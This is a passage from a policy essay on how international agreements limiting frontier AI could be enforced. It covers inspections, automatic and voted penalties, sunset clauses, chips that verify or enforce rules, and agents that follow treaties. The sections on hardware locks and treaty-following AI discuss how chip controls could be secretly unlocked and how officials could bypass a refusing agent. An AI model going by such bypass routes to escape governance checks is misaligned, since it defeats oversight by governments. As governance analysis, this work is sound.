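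Baker and colleagues note that nobody has carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or preferred to settle their suspicions privately. Either way, we don't know whether a great power would allow such an inspection.

Penalties can also start by default or by a vote. Under the plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, penalties required a new vote, which let Russia protect Syria. Snapback restored sanctions on Iran automatically, so Russia could not protect Iran. Requiring a vote makes a wrongful penalty unlikely, but it also makes a deserved penalty against a permanent member or its friends nearly impossible. Automatic return makes both kinds of penalty more likely. Another advantage of a vote is that the enforcer learns in advance who will help apply the penalty. With snapback, two permanent members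 would not help administer the restored sanctions.

Trade law combines automatic penalties with a ruling on whether they are justified. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Since then, rulings at the World Trade Organization take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may retaliate, but arbitrators can limit the amount. In a dispute over European banana imports, the United States wanted to impose penalties worth $520 million a year, and in 1999 the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million.

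Under this system, the dispute over authority can shift from the penalty to the judges. The United States accused the organisation's appeal judges of exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments, so from December 2019 the appeals body had too few members to hear cases. A government that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

Trade disputes also take years to resolve, which would be far too slow for a suspected training run. A small panel could rule on an AI case within days if it had to decide only simple questions, such as whether the accuser gave notice and whether the accused refused an inspection. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The panel then wouldn't have to establish what the chips were doing before allowing a penalty.

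A sensible compromise would be to make inspections automatic, along with limited penalties once the panel has ruled, and to require a new vote before any use of force. States would keep whatever right of self-defence they already had, so this wouldn't prevent every strike. But an accuser that acted alone could no longer say the agreement authorised it to.

### Mandates that run out

After NATO's open-ended mandate in Libya, Brazil called for closer monitoring in its "responsibility while protecting" proposal. An AI mandate could be much narrower. It might authorise officials to seize the chips at one named site within 30 days, and require weekly reports and a new decision for any further step.

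There is some evidence that such limits make objectors more willing to accept a mandate. Russia and China allowed the Gaza mission of 2025, which had such limits, although they had other reasons to do so. But such limits also allow a single state to end a mandate by refusing to renew it, as Russia did with aid deliveries to Syria and as Russia and China did with the Iran panel.

Letting inspections lapse too early does much more harm than letting penalties lapse too early. Governments can replace a penalty that has lapsed, but without inspections they may not know that a penalty is needed. Negotiators could therefore put end dates on penalties and let inspections continue until a large majority votes to stop them. A violator could still try to obstruct a 30-day seizure order until it expires, so the order should allow an extension if the accused has obstructed it.

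An entire agreement can also end when a condition is met, such as enough progress in making AI safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds a conflict between accuracy and clarity in the conditions for relaxing restrictions. Progress in safety research may be the condition that matters most, but it is hard to say exactly how much is enough, or to produce evidence of it that every signatory trusts. A fixed date is a cruder condition, but signatories can't dispute whether it has arrived.

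The same paper argues that governments want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. They are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. This is an argument against Scher and colleagues' rule that a departing state must first give up its large clusters, though they have good reasons for it.

### Smaller penalties and separate agreements

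An agreement can limit penalties to the loss of benefits it provides. When OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, including its vote, Syria still had to admit inspectors. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government should first try to retaliate in the same sector as the violation and can move to other sectors only if retaliating in that sector would not be practicable or effective. An AI agreement might give members access to shared models, technical help and a supply of chips, and withdraw those benefits in stages as a penalty.

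Letting enforcers take away only the benefits of membership would greatly reduce the risk of joining. In the earlier example, membership was worth 10 to a state, but a hostile enforcer could inflict a loss of 40. Under this limit, the state can lose at most 10, so even a very suspicious government has little reason to stay out. The argument fails if the state has made itself vulnerable by joining, for instance by closing its own chip factories because the agreement promised it a supply of chips.

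A violator would also lose no more than 10, which may be less than it gains by cheating, especially if it can make its own chips. For a serious violation, other members would probably want a penalty larger than the benefits they had provided.

Governments can also limit the damage by keeping agreements separate. The dispute over Iran reached the sanctions committee for Haiti because members negotiated all the committee chairs as one package. An agreement on military AI and one on limits to AI training could have separate officials and budgets, so that blocking one would not block the other.

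In *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), published by Singapore's RSIS, Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy predicts piecemeal rules because the major military powers don't want limits and can block a comprehensive treaty in bodies that decide by consensus. He suggests starting with national promises never to use AI in nuclear command and control, which the Security Council could then endorse. Such promises are quick to make but easy to revoke and hard to verify.

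A side agreement can sometimes avoid a dispute over authority. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan, whose status China contests, admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might matter for AI because TSMC is Taiwanese.

Keeping agreements separate also makes it harder for states to use one agreement to get compliance with another, as the United States did over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Formally separate AI agreements might still be connected. If they all relied on the same register of chips, a dispute over the register would affect all of them.

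### Chips that report and chips that refuse

The security processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could either verify compliance or enforce it. A verifying chip proves statements about what it has run, such as that it did not train a model above a certain size. Its owner can refuse to provide the proof, and other governments then decide how to respond. An enforcing chip will not run forbidden work, and any update to its rules would need cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating governments.

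Chips that enforce rules themselves avoid some disputes over authority, because the parties agree on the rules in advance and nobody has to decide on a penalty later. They would also keep enforcing the rules after being smuggled abroad. Chips that only verify compliance are little use once they disappear, and a government could falsely claim that smugglers had taken chips it had moved to a secret data centre.

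Writing the rules would be difficult because the chip would have to identify dangerous computations from technical information alone, and the danger often depends on how people use the result. The same analysis of a virus could help make a vaccine or a weapon.

A more serious objection is that the locks could fail on one side only. If one country secretly learns how to unlock its chips while its rival's stay locked, it can race ahead, and if updates need every government's signature, it can also block its rival from changing the rules. If the chips instead verify compliance, the rival can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a violation, so the first to cheat gains less of a lead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

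A simple model of a race between two blocs supports this. Suppose winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much to a bloc as keeping the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75 percent chance of winning. A perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race could then be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. The result depends on both governments believing in that risk and on the agreement removing it.

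Some devices would require regular operating licences. If each bloc could withhold licences from the other, a government could stop a suspicious project without bombing it. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive variant of MAIM. But a government could also withhold licences on doubtful evidence, and could shut down a rival's hospitals and banks along with its laboratories if they all used the same chips. Requiring several governments to agree to any shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse, but a violator's allies could then protect it.

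Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement in which a country licenses its own chips, and its rival would learn if it had licensed undeclared ones but could not switch anything off. This seems the better starting point, since the technology is still insecure. In 2024, researchers and the companies themselves found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

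### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could build treaty rules into AI systems instead of chips. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, an agent that ran a navy's computers would schedule weather forecasts but refuse to start a training run above the agreed limit. Such agents might reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and make it harder for states to use their agents to exploit loopholes. The restriction is also narrower than a chip lock, because the agent refuses only the forbidden act and the navy can still use its computers for other work.

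The first objection is that such an agent may be hard to build reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the task probably feasible for the AI systems of 2024, given a few years of research and substantial effort. For more capable systems it may be extremely difficult, because it resembles the general problem of making AI do what people intend. The proposal could therefore fail with the systems that governments most want to control.

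A rival would also have to know that the agent in use was the one it had tested, which requires the same verification of models and computers as before. And officials could bypass the agent by starting the training run themselves.

Even a perfectly obedient AI agent has to decide what the treaty means. Two governments' agents might disagree about whether an action was "measured", just as their lawyers would. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or giving each treaty its own interpretive rules and arbitration body. Arbitration could settle the disagreement only if both governments accepted the arbitrator's authority. The paper also argues that states should be legally responsible for what their agents do, which would at least stop a government from blaming a violation on its software.

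### What reassurance costs

Most limits on an enforcer protect guilty states as well as innocent ones. Suppose again that membership is worth 10 and that a state estimates a 0.3 chance of being wrongly punished. A state that cheats gains 15 and has a 0.5 chance of being punished. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the two problems interact.

| Design | Maximum penalty | Chance that an innocent state is punished | Chance that a cheat is punished | Value of joining honestly | Expected penalty for cheating |
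|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh penalty | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −2 | 20 |
| Milder penalty | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Milder penalty, better evidence | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8 | 18 |

The harsh penalty would deter cheating, but the state won't join under it. It joins under the milder penalty but then has a reason to cheat, because the expected penalty of 10 is less than the gain of 15. Better evidence solves both problems in this example, but it would help much less if the state feared bad faith.

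Delay can undo the improvement, as Fearon's model would predict. If consultations and appeals give the cheat extra time worth 4, its gain rises from 15 to 19, and the expected penalty of 18 no longer deters it.

A cautious agreement and a fast one would lead to very different disputes over the 2,000 undeclared H100s beside a naval base.

| | Long talks and a fresh vote | Automatic inspection and limited penalties |
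|---|---|---|
| Private talks | 30 days | 2 days |
| Inspection | Needs the rival's consent | Goes ahead unless a large majority of uninvolved states stop it |
| If the rival refuses | It vetoes any penalty | A panel confirms the refusal by day 6, and the rival loses shared benefits |
| Use of force | Needs another vote | Needs another vote |
| Training possible by then | About five times the banned limit | About the banned limit |

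*Both designs are invented. The last row assumes that the chips train a model continuously from day 0 to the end of the talks in the first design, and to the panel's ruling in the second.*

The cautious agreement gives an innocent rival plenty of time to explain its weather models, but a guilty rival could use that time to finish training. An accuser that expected a veto would also have little reason to wait. The fast agreement would produce a finding within a week, and other governments could accept it without trusting the accuser. But it would not stop the chips from running, so the accuser might still strike. A rival with real naval secrets in the building could also lose its benefits for protecting them.

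Negotiators can make more time for fair procedures by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. The hidden cluster would need about 19 months to reach that level, so 30 days of talks would take up about 5 percent of that time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, after two years the same cluster would need about 65 days, and the talks would take up nearly half of them. The parties would have to lower the limit or shorten the talks, and a lower limit would bring more harmless computers under inspection.
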